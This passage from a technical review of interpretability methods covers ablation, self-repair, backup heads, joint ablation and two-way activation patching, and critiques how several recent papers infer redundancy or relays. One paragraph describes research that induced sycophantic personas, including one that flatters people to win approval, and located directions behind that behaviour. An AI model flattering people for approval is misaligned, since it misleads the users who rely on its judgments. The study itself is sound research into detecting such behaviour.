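| Opposite effects that cancel | A later component works against the signal in the ordinary run and stops after the ablation | No |
| Saturated endpoint | The logit difference falls although accuracy doesn't | Not shown |
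| Wrong prompts | The effect appears on prompts that need the component | Not shown |

Cancelling effects are easy to confuse with self-repair. Suppose we add two components to the example circuit, D = S and E = −D, and both write into y. With x = 1, D writes 1 and E writes −1. If we remove D, E rises from −1 to 0 and y doesn't change. If we remove A, R rises from 0 to 1 and y doesn't change. In both cases a later component's output rises by 1 to offset the removal, but D had no net effect on y to begin with, because E was already cancelling it. We can tell the two cases apart by removing only the later component, since y rises by 1 without E and stays the same without R.

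Ablating the Phi-4-mini head alone left refusals unchanged, but swapping its activations between prompts had a measurable effect, so the endpoint may have been saturated.

Removing a component tells us little about a behaviour if the model barely shows that behaviour on the prompt. Taylor (2026), in *Directional Routing in Transformers*, studied a 433-million-parameter model with an added router, a small network that decides which parts of each head's output to suppress. On "The capital of France is", the model normally gave "Paris" a probability of only 0.00119, and its top prediction was "the". Removing the main head that promotes "Paris" raised that probability to 1.22 times its normal value. Taylor concludes that no single head is necessary for factual recall, but the result on this prompt is little evidence for that.

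Averaging over too many prompts can have a similar effect. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2 small's residual stream during the Alice and Bob task and found features that each respond to one of 16 names. Removing the "Mary" feature lowered the right answer's lead by 0.97 logits when the answer was "Mary". Removing features like this had almost no effect on prompts with other answers, so the average effect of removing the "Mary" feature would be only about 0.06 logits if all 16 names were equally common.

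### Causes that fail the counterfactual test

Most ablation experiments rely on a counterfactual theory of causation, which David Hume stated in 1748 and the philosopher David Lewis made precise in 1973. On Lewis's account, an event E depends on C if E would happen with C but not without it. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, explains why this test can miss real causes in a neural network.

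In a standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle. If something counts as a cause only when the effect would not have happened without it, neither rock caused the bottle to break. Philosophers call this overdetermination. The same thing happens in a network when two components both supply a signal that a later component needs from only one of them.

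Now suppose that Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, so Billy's rock hits nothing. Suzy's throw caused the break, but the bottle would still have broken without it. This is pre-emption, and the example circuit has the same structure. With x = 1, A supplies the signal and keeps R at 0. A produces the output on this run, even though removing A would not change the output.

The distinction affects how a researcher can look for the other route. In pre-emption, removing one component makes another start working, so we can ablate A and look for later components that change. In overdetermination nothing else changes, so it's much less clear where to look. Ordinary ablation finds the active cause in a case of pre-emption only if the backup is incomplete. Mueller writes that it would find the active cause and miss only the idle backup, but in the example circuit R replaces A completely,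 so ablating either one alone has no effect.

Mueller also raises the problem that dependence isn't always transitive. A hiker sees a boulder rolling towards her, ducks, and survives. Her survival depends on ducking, and ducking depends on the boulder, but she would also have survived without the boulder. In a network, one component can strongly affect a second, and the second can strongly affect the output, without the first having any overall effect. We therefore can't multiply the strengths of two links in a circuit diagram and assume that the product is the effect of ablating the first component.

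In some chains of three components, the last does depend on the first. Mueller cites a condition under which this is guaranteed, where the middle component lies on every path between the other two and the first can set it to any of its values. This condition requires a bottleneck, and Mueller sees no reason to expect one at the level of single neurons, heads or features, because a network has so many paths around each of them. If that's right, an ablation effect of zero is unsurprising for almost any component, including one that does nothing.

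Mueller considers other theories of causation but still prefers the counterfactual one, since researchers can intervene on a network as often as they like. Mueller's proposed remedy is to inject a component's activation when the component is inactive, as well as removing it when the component is active. This would reveal A's role in the example circuit.

Jain and colleagues induced three types of sycophancy with persona descriptions and found directions in the residual stream that distinguish each type from a neutral run. For the persona that flatters people to win approval, adding eight directions at layer 18 of a neutral run reproduced 98% of the shift in behaviour. Yet removing 32 such directions from that layer in a sycophantic run did only about 0.2% as much damage as zeroing the whole layer, after subtracting the damage from removing random directions. They conclude that the directions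 are not a bottleneck, which seems right. The persona information probably still reached the output from the prompt, because they removed the directions only at the last token and later heads could read the description again from earlier tokens.

### Backup heads and self-repair

The best-known backups come from the Alice and Bob task. Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 small that contribute more when the heads that normally supply the answer are removed, and named them backup heads. They suspected the cause was dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network, which might lead the network to develop backups.

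*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for self-repair, although it may still contribute in GPT-2. The study used prompts that call for a fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". It measured how much each attention and MLP layer contributed directly to the model's top answer, and compared this with the damage from replacing that layer's output with its output on other prompts.

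McGrath and colleagues found that, for most layers and prompts, ablating a layer did less damage than losing its direct contribution alone would, even though ablation can also disrupt later layers. In one example, after they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the answer than before, while most other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off.

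They also found that many late MLP layers normally lower the top answer's logit, and lower it less when an attention layer that promotes the answer is missing. This is the cancelling pattern of D and E. To measure both responses together, they added up the changes in later layers' direct contributions:

compensation = sum over later layers of (direct contribution after ablation − direct contribution before)

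*The Hydra Effect* reports that, across 1,209 prompts, this self-repair restored about 70% of the lost logits in the middle layers, where it was strongest. If a layer directly contributes 2 logits, ablating it would then lower the final logit by about 0.6. Self-repair on that scale makes an effect smaller but doesn't make it zero, so a researcher who finds a true zero can't explain it by the Hydra effect alone.

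The 70% figure also combines two mechanisms with different implications for a relay claim. An attention layer that starts promoting the answer provides another route, but an MLP layer that stops suppressing the answer doesn't. Compensation was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where it accounted for 92% of the variation in how later layers responded. Almost all of it came from MLP layers that reduced their suppression, so it is weak evidence for backups.

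More recent work suggests that many models do a lot of cancelling during ordinary runs. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine similarity between the vectors that neighbouring layers write. This is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for unrelated vectors and −1 for opposite ones. In five of the seven model families they tested (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the average similarity between neighbours was about −0.2, and some pairs reached −0.4. Layers further apart didn't oppose each other on average. In OLMo 7B, the pattern began to appear about a fifth of the way through training.

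Patrawala and colleagues then changed how much of one layer's contribution the next layer received. When they doubled the contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the cosine similarity became positive, most clearly in early layers. We would expect a value near zero if the next layer had only stopped correcting, so a positive value suggests the next layer wrote some of the missing vector itself. Patrawala and colleagues caution that this may be a separate self-repair mechanism, and that removing a layer's contribution puts the model in a state it does not normally reach.

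The correction is also selective. Along the main directions of a layer's contribution, the next layer's responses clustered around −1 (complete reversal) and 0.5 (reinforcement). Anything written along a fully reversed direction is gone one layer later, much like the early head's output in GELU-4L, so removing it can have no effect even when there is no other route.

Patrawala and colleagues found no such pattern in GPT-2, so its backup heads must have another explanation. This difference also means that self-repair results from GPT-2, the model used in much of this research, may not apply to newer models. However, Patrawala and colleagues tested whole layers, and a single head in Llama 3 may not follow the pattern of its layer.

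### Joint ablation

We can test for a backup by ablating two components separately and then together, and comparing the joint damage with the sum of the single effects. In the example circuit with x = 1, zeroing A or R alone leaves y at 3, but zeroing both lowers it to 2.

| Arrangement | Remove one | Remove the other | Sum | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component and backup (A and R) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
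| Independent contributions of 1 each | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Parts in series (S and A, in a circuit without R) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Two signals that a later component needs together | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

If removing two components together does more damage than the sum of removing each alone, this suggests that they are backups or duplicates, since one can make up for the loss of the other. Damage below the sum suggests that the components are in series, or that their effects overlap for some other reason. For example, if a signal has to pass through both S and A, removing A after S does no further damage.

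The rule works only if independent effects add up on the chosen measure. Effects on logit differences roughly do, but effects on accuracy don't. Suppose the right answer leads by 5 logits, with two independent heads adding 3 each and the rest of the network subtracting 1. Ablating either head alone cuts the lead to 2, so the answer stays right and accuracy doesn't change. Ablating both cuts it to −1, so the answer becomes wrong and accuracy on this prompt falls by 100 points. Judged by accuracy, the heads look like perfect backups for each other, although neither responds to the loss of the other.

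For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the shift in the model's predictions. If two heads each cause the same shift, removing both doubles the shift and quadruples the divergence, making it twice the sum of the heads' separate divergences. If they cause equal and opposite shifts, removing both gives a divergence of zero. The ratio of the joint divergence to the sum can therefore fall anywhere from 0 to 2, even when the heads are independent.

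Joint ablation also tests only the components we choose. If a signal has three copies, removing any two of them still does not change the output. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three, and larger groups soon become too numerous to test. Mueller suggests a greedy search, which builds up a group one component at a time, but this has no useful starting point when ablating each component alone has zero effect. For pre-emption, a better approach is to start with one ablation and add the later components that respond to it.

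A joint effect also needs a control, since removing enough of any network will break it. Taylor removed three heads together that seemed to perform induction (continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text). Accuracy fell only from 93.4% to 92.5%, while removing control heads lowered it to 86.6%. Either the model has further backups outside the group or those three heads were never important for the task, and joint ablation of this group can't distinguish between these explanations.

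Taylor contrasts the heads with the router, which looks like a bottleneck because disabling it reduced induction accuracy to 0%. But some of that drop may come from the replacement value. On the Paris prompt, setting all the router's weights to 0 lowered the logit for "Paris" from 4.73 to −6.21, but setting them to 0.5 lowered it only to 4.10.

### Heads that matter together

*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) gives the clearest recent example of joint damage that exceeds the sum of the individual damages. Ye trained small transformers to reverse or sort lists of three to seven whole numbers, then tested them on lists of eight to eleven. Each model had four layers of four heads and one MLP, for a total of 20 components. An answer counted as correct only if the entire list was right.

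Ye scored each component by the size of a gradient, averaged over 50 batches:

score = ‖∂L/∂W‖ / √N

L is the loss, W is the set of weights that determine what the component writes, and N is the number of those weights. Unlike the attribution scores in earlier sections, which use gradients with respect to activations, Ye's score measures how sensitive the loss is to small changes in a component's weights. It doesn't measure how much the component contributed to an answer, so an indispensable head can score low if no small change to its weights would improve it.

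Ye compared this gradient score with the fall in accuracy after mean ablation. The rank correlation averaged 0.72 for reversing and 0.27 for sorting, where it ranged from −0.18 to 0.64 across ten separately trained models. Zero ablation gave similar averages of 0.73 and 0.34. Ye calls components "Gradient Bloats" if they rank at least six places higher by gradient than by ablation, and "Hidden Heroes" if they rank at least six places lower. In the sorting models, most of the heads that were Gradient Bloats were in the second layer, where gradients were largest, and most of those that were Hidden Heroes were in the last layer, where gradients were smallest.

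Removing one of the high-gradient heads from a sorting model lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing all of them together lowered it by 43.8 points. In two of the ten models, joint removal reduced accuracy to zero, a drop of 72 points in the first and 73 in the second. Removing the same heads one at a time lowered accuracy by an average of 2.7 points in the first model and raised it by 0.5 points in the second. A researcher who tested these heads only one at a time would have found that they all looked dispensable.

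Ablating the high-gradient heads together did about four times the damage expected from the sum of their individual effects. Ye reports 14 times, but that figure compares the joint damage with the average damage from one head. Ye's counts total 35 high-gradient heads across the ten models, or about 3.5 per model, so the individual effects add up to a loss of roughly 11 points. One model showed no excess. Ablating its heads caused an average loss of 9 points individually and 14 points together, less than the 18 expected from even two such heads.

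Ye concludes that the heads form a redundant circuit in which they compensate for one another. The results fit that explanation, but they also fit heads that work independently. A sorting model outputs the right number whenever that number has the highest logit, so it may be able to lose one head's contribution without an error but not several. Ye didn't measure whether the remaining heads changed their output after an ablation. Repeating the joint ablations and measuring logit differences would help settle which explanation is right, as would ablating random groups of the same number of heads.

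The experiment also doesn't support a general claim that large gradients identify the wrong components. Ye removed the top two high-gradient components together, and did the same with the top two low-gradient components. Sorting models lost 25.4 points without the high-gradient pair and 13.9 without the low-gradient pair, though the high-gradient results varied widely between models (standard deviation 23.2). The gradient ranking was misleading about single heads but put the more damaging pair first. The paper's most striking figure for low-gradient components, a loss of 36.4 points, comes from the reversing task, where gradients and ablations agreed fairly well overall.

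### When authors infer compensation from damage below the sum

If heads back each other up, the damage should be greatest when all of them are ablated, because a head that has been removed can't compensate for anything. Some researchers instead treat joint damage below the sum of the single effects as evidence of compensation. Jain and colleagues ablated six important sycophancy heads together and measured a KL divergence only 0.17 to 0.24 times the sum of the single effects. They concluded that the heads compensate for each other almost entirely when all six are ablated.

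The pairs they call "strongly redundant" suggest a different explanation. For heads 22.10 and 22.11, the single effects add up to 0.019 and the joint effect is about 0.0045. Removing at least one of the heads alone must therefore do 0.0095 or more of damage, and removing the other as well undoes more than half of it. Backups wouldn't produce this, and the heads can't be in series because they are in the same layer. They most likely push the model's predictions in opposite directions. The same arithmetic holds for the other two pairs with this label.

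Jain and colleagues describe heads 22.9 and 22.3 as "synergistic", with complementary roles, because removing both does 1.74 times as much damage as the sum of removing each alone. If a single function required both heads, removing either would already break it, and the joint damage would be below the sum. Damage above the sum is the pattern expected when heads back each other up. However, the 1.74 ratio may not show any interaction, since two independent heads that push in similar directions can produce a ratio of up to 2 when damage is measured by KL divergence.

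In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) makes a similar inference about Geneformer, the model of gene activity from an earlier section. Kendiukhov ablated features from layers 0, 5 and 11 in groups of three with related biological labels, and measured the change in features at layer 17. Removing two features together had about 0.74 times the summed effect of removing each alone, and removing three had 0.59 times the sum. Kendiukhov concludes that redundancy deepens as more features are removed.

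If removing one feature alone has an effect of 1, the ratios imply a joint effect of about 1.48 for two features and 1.77 for three, so the second removal adds 0.48 and the third adds 0.29. If the features were redundant copies, the added damage should rise with each removal, because the signal is lost only when the last copy is removed. We would expect the added damage to fall if the features lie partly in series, which is plausible because the three features in each group come from successively later layers. It could also fall if some of the effects have opposite signs, because Kendiukhov adds up their absolute values.

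The one group that combined two different biological processes had a ratio of 0.56, slightly lower than the average for groups from a single process. If shared biological information caused the low ratios, that group should have had a higher ratio. The effects were also measured on internal features, so even a correct interpretation of the ratios wouldn't show how much the model's predictions depend on any of those features.

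For Munigety's features, the joint damage is close to the sum of the individual effects. Removing fifteen name features together left GPT-2 small correct on 98.4% of prompts, and Munigety concludes that the network has redundant pathways. But accuracy was also 98.4% after removing just one feature, so this result is little evidence about the other fourteen. The right answer's average lead did fall, from 3.71 logits to 3.33.

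Each feature serves one name, so most of the fifteen are irrelevant to any given prompt, and removing them together doesn't test whether they back each other up. For the ten features with published single effects, the losses on their own names add up to 6.51 logits. Spread over 16 names, that predicts an average fall of 0.41. The measured fall for those ten was 0.39, which gives no sign of backups within the group. "Mary" stays ahead without its feature because its lead was large, and perhaps because other features or later heads also supply the name. Three features outside Munigety's top ten dominated on names that the autoencoder hadn't seen in training, so a search for backups should also include less selective features.

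Munigety also calls head 10.7 a backup head because patching in its clean activation moves the model away from the right answer. But a head that works against the right answer in ordinary runs has the opposite role from a backup, even if it does so less after another head is removed and so helps limit the damage.

### AND, OR and adding links

Researchers can also use joint ablation to classify the links that feed a single component. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, a 2025 conference paper by Chen, Zhu and colleagues, defines three kinds of link between a set of senders and a receiver. In an AND gate, the receiver needs every sender. In an OR gate, any one sender is enough. In an ADDER gate, each sender contributes its own share.

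They identify the gates by patching in both directions. As in Heimersheim and Nanda's logic-gate example, noising one sender tends to miss OR links, and denoising one tends to miss AND links. They therefore classify a link as AND if it appears only under noising, as OR if it appears only under denoising, and as ADDER if it appears under both.

They checked the labels by cutting one or two links into the same receiver in GPT-2 small, on the Alice and Bob task. Cutting two AND links changed the output about as much as cutting one, while cutting two ADDER links changed it much more. Cutting a single OR link had little effect, but the method partly guarantees this, because it labels a link OR only if noising that link has too small an effect to detect. Cutting all of an OR gate's links is a more informative test.

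In 2024, Mueller knew of examples of pre-emption in large language models but none of simultaneous overdetermination. OR links may be examples of the latter. When we cut a link instead of ablating a whole component, the other senders' outputs stay the same, because they run before the receiver and the cut changes only what the receiver reads. If the receiver still works, it must already have been getting enough input from the other senders. Real OR links would therefore be cases of overdetermination, at least at that receiver, although GPT-2 small is not a large model by current standards.

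The senders in an OR gate nearly always had the same function in the circuit Wang and colleagues had mapped, as we'd expect of duplicates. AND gates usually joined heads with different functions. ADDER gates contributed most to the output, which fits Mueller's suggestion that causes in a network usually add up, so that each component has a measurable effect.

The method used to find the circuit affects which duplicates appear in it. Gradient-based methods with noising found no OR links, because the receiver's response is flat when several senders are active. Methods that test links one at a time usually kept one link from each OR gate, and the order of testing determined which one. A head left out of such a circuit may be just as capable of driving the behaviour as the one that was kept.

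Chen, Zhu and colleagues can't say how common each gate is, because the proportions changed with the search method. Greedy search found nearly equal numbers of the three kinds, while a method that learns which links to keep found many more ADDER links. The labels also depend on the cut-off chosen for each direction of patching. If the noising circuit contains many more links than the denoising circuit, some ADDER links will appear only under noising and get the AND label. They reduce this problem by giving both circuits the same number of links, but a link near the cut-off can still change category when the circuit size changes.

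## Tests that separate a relay from a bottleneck

Suppose a component has a high attribution score, but ablating it changes nothing. To test whether it is a relay, a researcher can patch it in both directions between matched prompts, ablate it again while holding a suspected backup fixed, and cut its connections to see which later components use its signal. These experiments need a measure that can still rise or fall, such as a logit difference. In the example circuit, the measure is y, which is 3 when x = 1 and 2 when x = 0.

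### Patching in both directions

Putting A's value from x = 0 into the x = 1 run sets A to 0. R rises from 0 to 1 and y stays at 3, so A's signal isn't necessary. Putting A's value from x = 1 into the x = 0 run sets A to 1. R stays at 0 because S is 0, and y rises from 2 to 3, the full difference between the prompts, so A's signal is sufficient. The same swaps on S lower y from 3 to 2 and raise it from 2 to 3, so S's signal is both necessary and sufficient. Swapping R or C changes nothing because each has the same value on both prompts.

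Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, treat the gap between the two directions as a quantity worth measuring. Write y(p, q) for the output when the model runs on prompt p but the component has its value from prompt q. Then

removal effect = y(1, 1) − y(1, 0)

insertion effect = y(0, 1) − y(0, 0)

interaction = removal effect − insertion effect

For A, the removal effect is 3 − 3 = 0 and the insertion effect is 3 − 2 = 1, so the interaction is −1. For S, both effects are 1 and the interaction is 0. A negative interaction means that the component matters less when the rest of the network also has the signal, as we'd expect if there is another route. A positive interaction means that the component matters more in that case.

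In GPT-2 small on the Alice and Bob task, head 9.9, which copies the answer to the output, had an insertion effect of 2.575 logits but a removal effect of only 0.294. It ranked first among the model's 144 heads by insertion and twelfth by removal. These results come from 1,000 prompt pairs in which the corrupted prompt has three different names. The heads that detect the repeated name had insertion effects near zero but clear removal effects, because their signal is useless unless later heads also receive the other inputs they depend on.

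We can't tell from a negative interaction which component is the backup, so finding it takes a separate experiment on the pair. Four of the heads that Wang and colleagues labelled as backups behave much like the main name-copying heads, and all four have negative interactions. But for three of them, the removal effect hardly changes when the main heads are ablated. Head 10.2 has an interaction of only −0.07, yet its removal effect grows from 0.05 to 0.31 when the main heads are ablated.

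A true bottleneck is a complete cut, meaning a set of states that every route passes through. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) proves that patching a complete cut produces exactly the total effect of changing the prompt. Patching S does this in both directions. Producing the full effect in only one direction doesn't prove that a component is a complete cut, because inserting A's signal also does this and A is not one. But a different result rules out a bottleneck. In the paper's rerun of a sentiment experiment on seven models, patching the states at the adjective and verb restored about 120% of the total effect at two layers of one model. A complete cut can't give more than 100%, so some of the signal at those layers must have travelled outside those two positions.

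*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* turns removal and insertion into scores. It gives Pythia-410M long strings of the letters B and C and measures how the model's preference between two answer words changes with the counts. If Δ is the difference in preference between the two counts, then

shrink = 1 − |difference left after ablation| / |Δ|

match = 1 − |Δ − change produced by patching| / |Δ|

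A has a shrink of 0, because zeroing it leaves the 1-point difference intact. Its match is 1 when it is patched into the x = 0 run and 0 when it is patched into the x = 1 run. The paper reports each direction as well as the average, because the average of 0.5 alone would suggest that A has half the effect in each direction.

According to the paper, patching can reveal an effect that ablation misses, because other components may preserve the difference between the prompts after an ablation. An ablation can also shrink that difference by disrupting the model, without moving its preference towards that of the other prompt. A component that scores well on both tests is therefore a much safer candidate for a bottleneck. With all the Bs placed first, one head had a shrink of 0.91 and an average match of 0.97, while random heads from the same layer had a shrink of about 0.02. With the Cs first,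 twelve heads together had a shrink of only 0.66 and an average match of 0.76. The single head is close to a bottleneck at the final token, where the interventions were made, but only for one fixed pair of prompts whose preferences differ by 0.24 logits.

In a 2026 experiment on Qwen1.5-1.8B, the attention output of layer 12 seemed important when it was copied between runs but not when it was zeroed. The prompt lists four fruits (peach, orange, grape and mango) and then repeats three of them, leaving the model to supply the fourth. The missing fruit is mango in the clean prompt and orange in the corrupted one. The logit for "Mango" minus the logit for "Orange" was 9.35 on the clean prompt and −10.72 on the corrupted one. Copying the layer's attention output from the clean run into the corrupted run closed 79.9% of the gap between these two values. But zeroing the same output in the clean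 run left 92.6% of the lead of "Mango" over "Orange". The researcher concluded that the layer is redundant in a clean run and becomes necessary in a corrupted one.

I'd expect that from a relay, but the other ablation result points elsewhere.

Zeroing the layer's output in the orange run moved the logit difference from −10.72 to 0.08, which removed the preference for "Orange", the right answer to that prompt. The gap between the two prompts shrank from 20.1 logits to about 8.6, so the model lost more than half of its ability to tell them apart. Zeroing the layer probably weakened the signal by nearly 6 logits on each prompt and pushed both predictions about 5 logits towards "Mango". These two changes almost cancel on the mango prompt. Replacing the output with its average over both prompts would avoid most of that push. Repeating the test on many sets of fruit would show whether the pattern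 holds beyond this pair.

Restoring head 4 or head 9 of that layer alone closed 17.2% of the gap, while restoring both closed 74.8%. When restoring two components together has a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, they probably depend on each other. If removing them together has a larger effect than the sum, that suggests they back each other up. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so a later component must combine their signals. This rules out the researcher's proposal that one head feeds the other.

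### Holding the suspected backup fixed

Two-way patching shows that something makes up for the loss of A, but doesn't identify it. To test whether a particular component is responsible, we ablate A while holding that component at its value from the ordinary run. With x = 1 and R held at 0, removing A lowers y from 3 to 2. A therefore has a direct effect of 1, which R's response had hidden.

Holding every later component fixed is less informative, because it only recovers the component's direct logit attribution (apart from the effect of normalisation). To find which later components the repair depends on, a researcher can start with all of them fixed and release one layer at a time. If the damage disappears when a particular layer is released, the repair depends on that layer, and if it fades gradually, the repair is spread across several layers. This takes about one run per layer, far fewer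 than testing every combination of components.

If removing one component lowers the output only when we hold a second component fixed, the second isn't necessarily a backup. In the cancelling pair from the previous section (D = S and E = −D), removing D while holding E at −1 also lowers y by 1. Two-way patching can distinguish a cancelling pair from a component with a backup. Inserting D's signal into the x = 0 run makes E fall to −1 and leaves y at 2, while inserting A's signal raises y to 3.

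If B₁ and B₂ both carry the signal and a later component needs only one of them, removing B₁ has no effect while B₂ is held at its ordinary value, because B₂ still carries the signal. To measure B₁'s effect, we have to set B₂ to its value from the other prompt, which makes the experiment a joint ablation. The choice of value doesn't matter for R, because R is 0 on both prompts.

The same technique can identify components that pass a signal on. Holding one of these components fixed reduces the damage, whereas holding a backup fixed increases it. If we remove S at x = 1 while holding A at 1, y stays at 3, so S's effect in that run goes through A.

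Zhang and colleagues used this approach to find out how Head 3, in the first block of their astronomy model, affects redshift estimates. They screened all 144 heads with a gradient score, ablated the five top-ranked heads outside the first block, and kept the four with the largest effects as candidate relays. They then removed Head 3 with those four heads frozen at their ordinary outputs and calculated

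mediated fraction = 1 − (damage with the four heads frozen / ordinary damage)

On the dustiest fifth of galaxies, the fraction was 3%, with a 95% interval from −0.6% to 6.4%. Freezing four control heads gave −4.1%, meaning the damage grew slightly. Freezing heads evidently has a small effect of its own, so a figure like 3% can't be interpreted without a control. Even measured against the control, the four candidates carry little of Head 3's effect. The fraction is undefined for a null ablation such as A's, where the ordinary damage is zero, so a researcher should report the two amounts of damage instead.

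### Cutting single connections

Patching a component changes the input to all the parts of the network that read its output, while path patching changes the input to only one of them. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) describes a version in which that part is the final sum, so the result is the direct effect defined in the first section. To test a connection between two components, the researcher computes the receiving component's output from the altered signal, puts that output into an otherwise ordinary run, and measures the result.

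At x = 1, we can replace the signal on individual connections in the example circuit with its x = 0 value and let everything after the connection respond:

| Connection changed | y | Fall in y |
|---|---|---|
| A to output | 2 | 1 |
| A to R | 4 | −1 |
| A to output and A to R | 3 | 0 |
| S to A | 3 | 0 |
| S to R | 3 | 0 |
| S to A and S to R | 2 | 1 |

Ablating A has no net effect because two effects of equal size cancel. A's direct connection to the output contributes 1, and its connection to R keeps R from contributing 1. The results for S show that testing connections one at a time can miss a bottleneck. S is the bottleneck, but removing either of its connections alone has no effect because the other route stays open.

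The result for the connection from S to A also depends on what we freeze. If R is free, it makes up for the loss and y stays at 3, but if we freeze R at 0, y falls to 2. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) leaves the other components free when it traces links between heads. Its scores therefore include paths through intermediate components, and the paper cautions that the scores don't establish direct communication between two heads.

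Zhang and colleagues also cut Head 3's connections to later heads one at a time. For each receiving head, they recomputed the queries, keys and values from a residual stream without Head 3's output, while every other head read the ordinary stream. The three most important connections accounted for 7.1%, 4.7% and 4.0% of Head 3's effect on the full test set. No control connection exceeded 0.2%. Cutting the connections to the four candidates changed those heads' outputs by 79% to 105% of their normal size. These heads therefore depend heavily on Head 3, but that dependence explains little of the change in the redshift estimate. Head 3 may act through MLP layers, through many weak connections at once, or by writing information that stays in the stream until the end. Zhang and colleagues tested none of these possibilities, so they conclude only that no dominant relay runs through the heads they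 examined.

Yao and colleagues measure how much of a neuron's effect goes through a particular head with what they call routed sufficiency. For a neuron n that comes before head h, they compute

routed sufficiency (n to h) = Suff(n) − Suff(n, with h blocked)

Suff(n) is the sufficiency score defined in the first section, and blocking the head means freezing what it carries from the neuron's token to the final token. If a neuron has a sufficiency of 0.10, and 0.03 remains with the head blocked, then 0.07 goes through that head. For a neuron that comes after the head, they patch the head and restore the neuron:

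routed sufficiency (h to n) = Suff(h) − Suff(h, with n restored)

Blocking covers only the content the head carries. If the neuron also changes where the head attends, that part of its effect isn't blocked, and the formula doesn't credit it to the head.

The result also depends on the base prompt. In the example circuit, with x = 1 as the base, giving S its value from x = 0 lowers y by the full 1 point. Holding A at 1 removes this change, so the routed sufficiency from S to A is 1. With x = 0 as the base, giving S its value from x = 1 raises y by 1. If A is held at 0, R switches on and y still rises by 1, so the routed sufficiency is 0. Blocking R alone also gives 0, and only blocking both A and R shows that the signal must pass through one of them.

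This could affect the agreement results, because the neurons that Yao and colleagues found at the subject respond strongly to plural nouns but respond to singular nouns about as much as to words that aren't nouns. Patching from plural to singular therefore inserts a signal, and patching the other way removes one. The published scores average over both kinds of pair, so they could hide a backup that works in only one direction. However, to avoid missing a route shared between the two heads they compare, Yao and colleagues block both heads together and treat a neuron as belonging to neither route if it loses less than 5% of its sufficiency.

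At the end of training, most of the signal goes through head 13.7, which is 67% necessary and 68% sufficient. For the next strongest head, the lower of these two scores is 14%. Head 13.7 is the main route for agreement but not a complete bottleneck, since a third of the agreement gap remains without it.

Researchers can also trace where a signal goes by measuring an intermediate result. In *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-2 Large two-step questions, such as who is the head of state of the country where Fernando Santos is a citizen. They measured how much each attention head restored the intermediate answer (Portugal) and the final one. They call the heads that mainly restored the intermediate answer "bridge heads", and these tended to come earlier in the network. But restoring an answer is evidence only of sufficiency, so the network might still answer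 correctly without any one of these heads.

### What each combination of results supports

| Inserting the signal | Removing the signal | Further result | Conclusion | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces the behaviour | Removes it | None needed | Bottleneck | S |
| Produces the behaviour | No effect | Removal does damage once a named backup is held fixed | Relay | A |
| Produces the behaviour | No effect | No backup found | Possible relay | Head 4 or 9 would need this test |
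| No effect | Removes it | The answer moves towards that of the other prompt | Bottleneck that needs another signal too | One input to an AND gate |
| No effect | No effect | Same output on both prompts | Constant | C |
| No effect | No effect | Output differs between prompts, and a later component cancels it | Cancelled contribution | D |
| No effect | No effect | Becomes active when another component is removed | Idle backup | R |
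| No effect | No effect | No effect even with later components held and likely partners removed | Inert on these prompts | A component that nothing reads |

A bottleneck is defined only by necessity, but sufficiency is still worth testing. If the component is also sufficient, general disruption is a less likely explanation for the damage seen in the necessity test. Real components usually fall between relay and bottleneck, so a necessity score of 0.67 is more informative than either label.

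A component can't be inert if its direct logit attribution differs between the matched prompts, since holding the later components fixed would reveal what it wrote. Inert components are more likely to be found among those that scored well on a probe, an attention pattern or a sum of absolute values. The status of Head 1 in the astronomy model is still open. Zhang and colleagues replaced its output with its output for a galaxy at a similar redshift but with a very different spatial extent, and the estimate hardly changed. They didn't try the reverse, inserting Head 1's correct output into a run where a compact blob had replaced the image. If that improved the estimate, Head 1 would be a good candidate for a relay; otherwise, it might be carrying information that nothing later uses.

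### The relay heads in the jet classifier

Rai and Ganguly describe three heads in the second layer of their jet classifier as relays because the heads have negative direct effects, one of them helps only when earlier heads are present, and the three are partly redundant. This evidence doesn't support the label in the strict sense, and it is weak even for the looser sense they use.

The direct effects come from patching each head's clean output into a corrupted run and dividing the change by the difference between the clean and corrupted runs. These are total effects, because later components can respond to the patch. A bigger problem is that the divisor is tiny. The mean logit difference in favour of a top quark was 0.021 on clean jets and 0.089 on corrupted ones, so the corruption hardly changed the average and left little to restore. Head 1.3's score of −2.48 corresponds to a change of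 about 0.17 logits. Elsewhere in the paper, jets from top quarks average about +3.7 and other jets about −2.5, so a clean mean near zero suggests that the calculation pooled both classes. If so, changes that help with one class could cancel changes that help with the other.

Rai and Ganguly's evidence that head 1.3 depends on earlier heads comes from switching off all the heads and restoring six of them one at a time. Restoring head 1.3 fifth raised the AUC from 0.909 to 0.947, a bigger gain than the three restorations before it. But they tried only one order. To show that the head needs the others, they would have to restore it earlier and find a smaller gain. Even then, a head that works only alongside others would resemble an input to an AND gate, which is closer to a bottleneck than to a relay.

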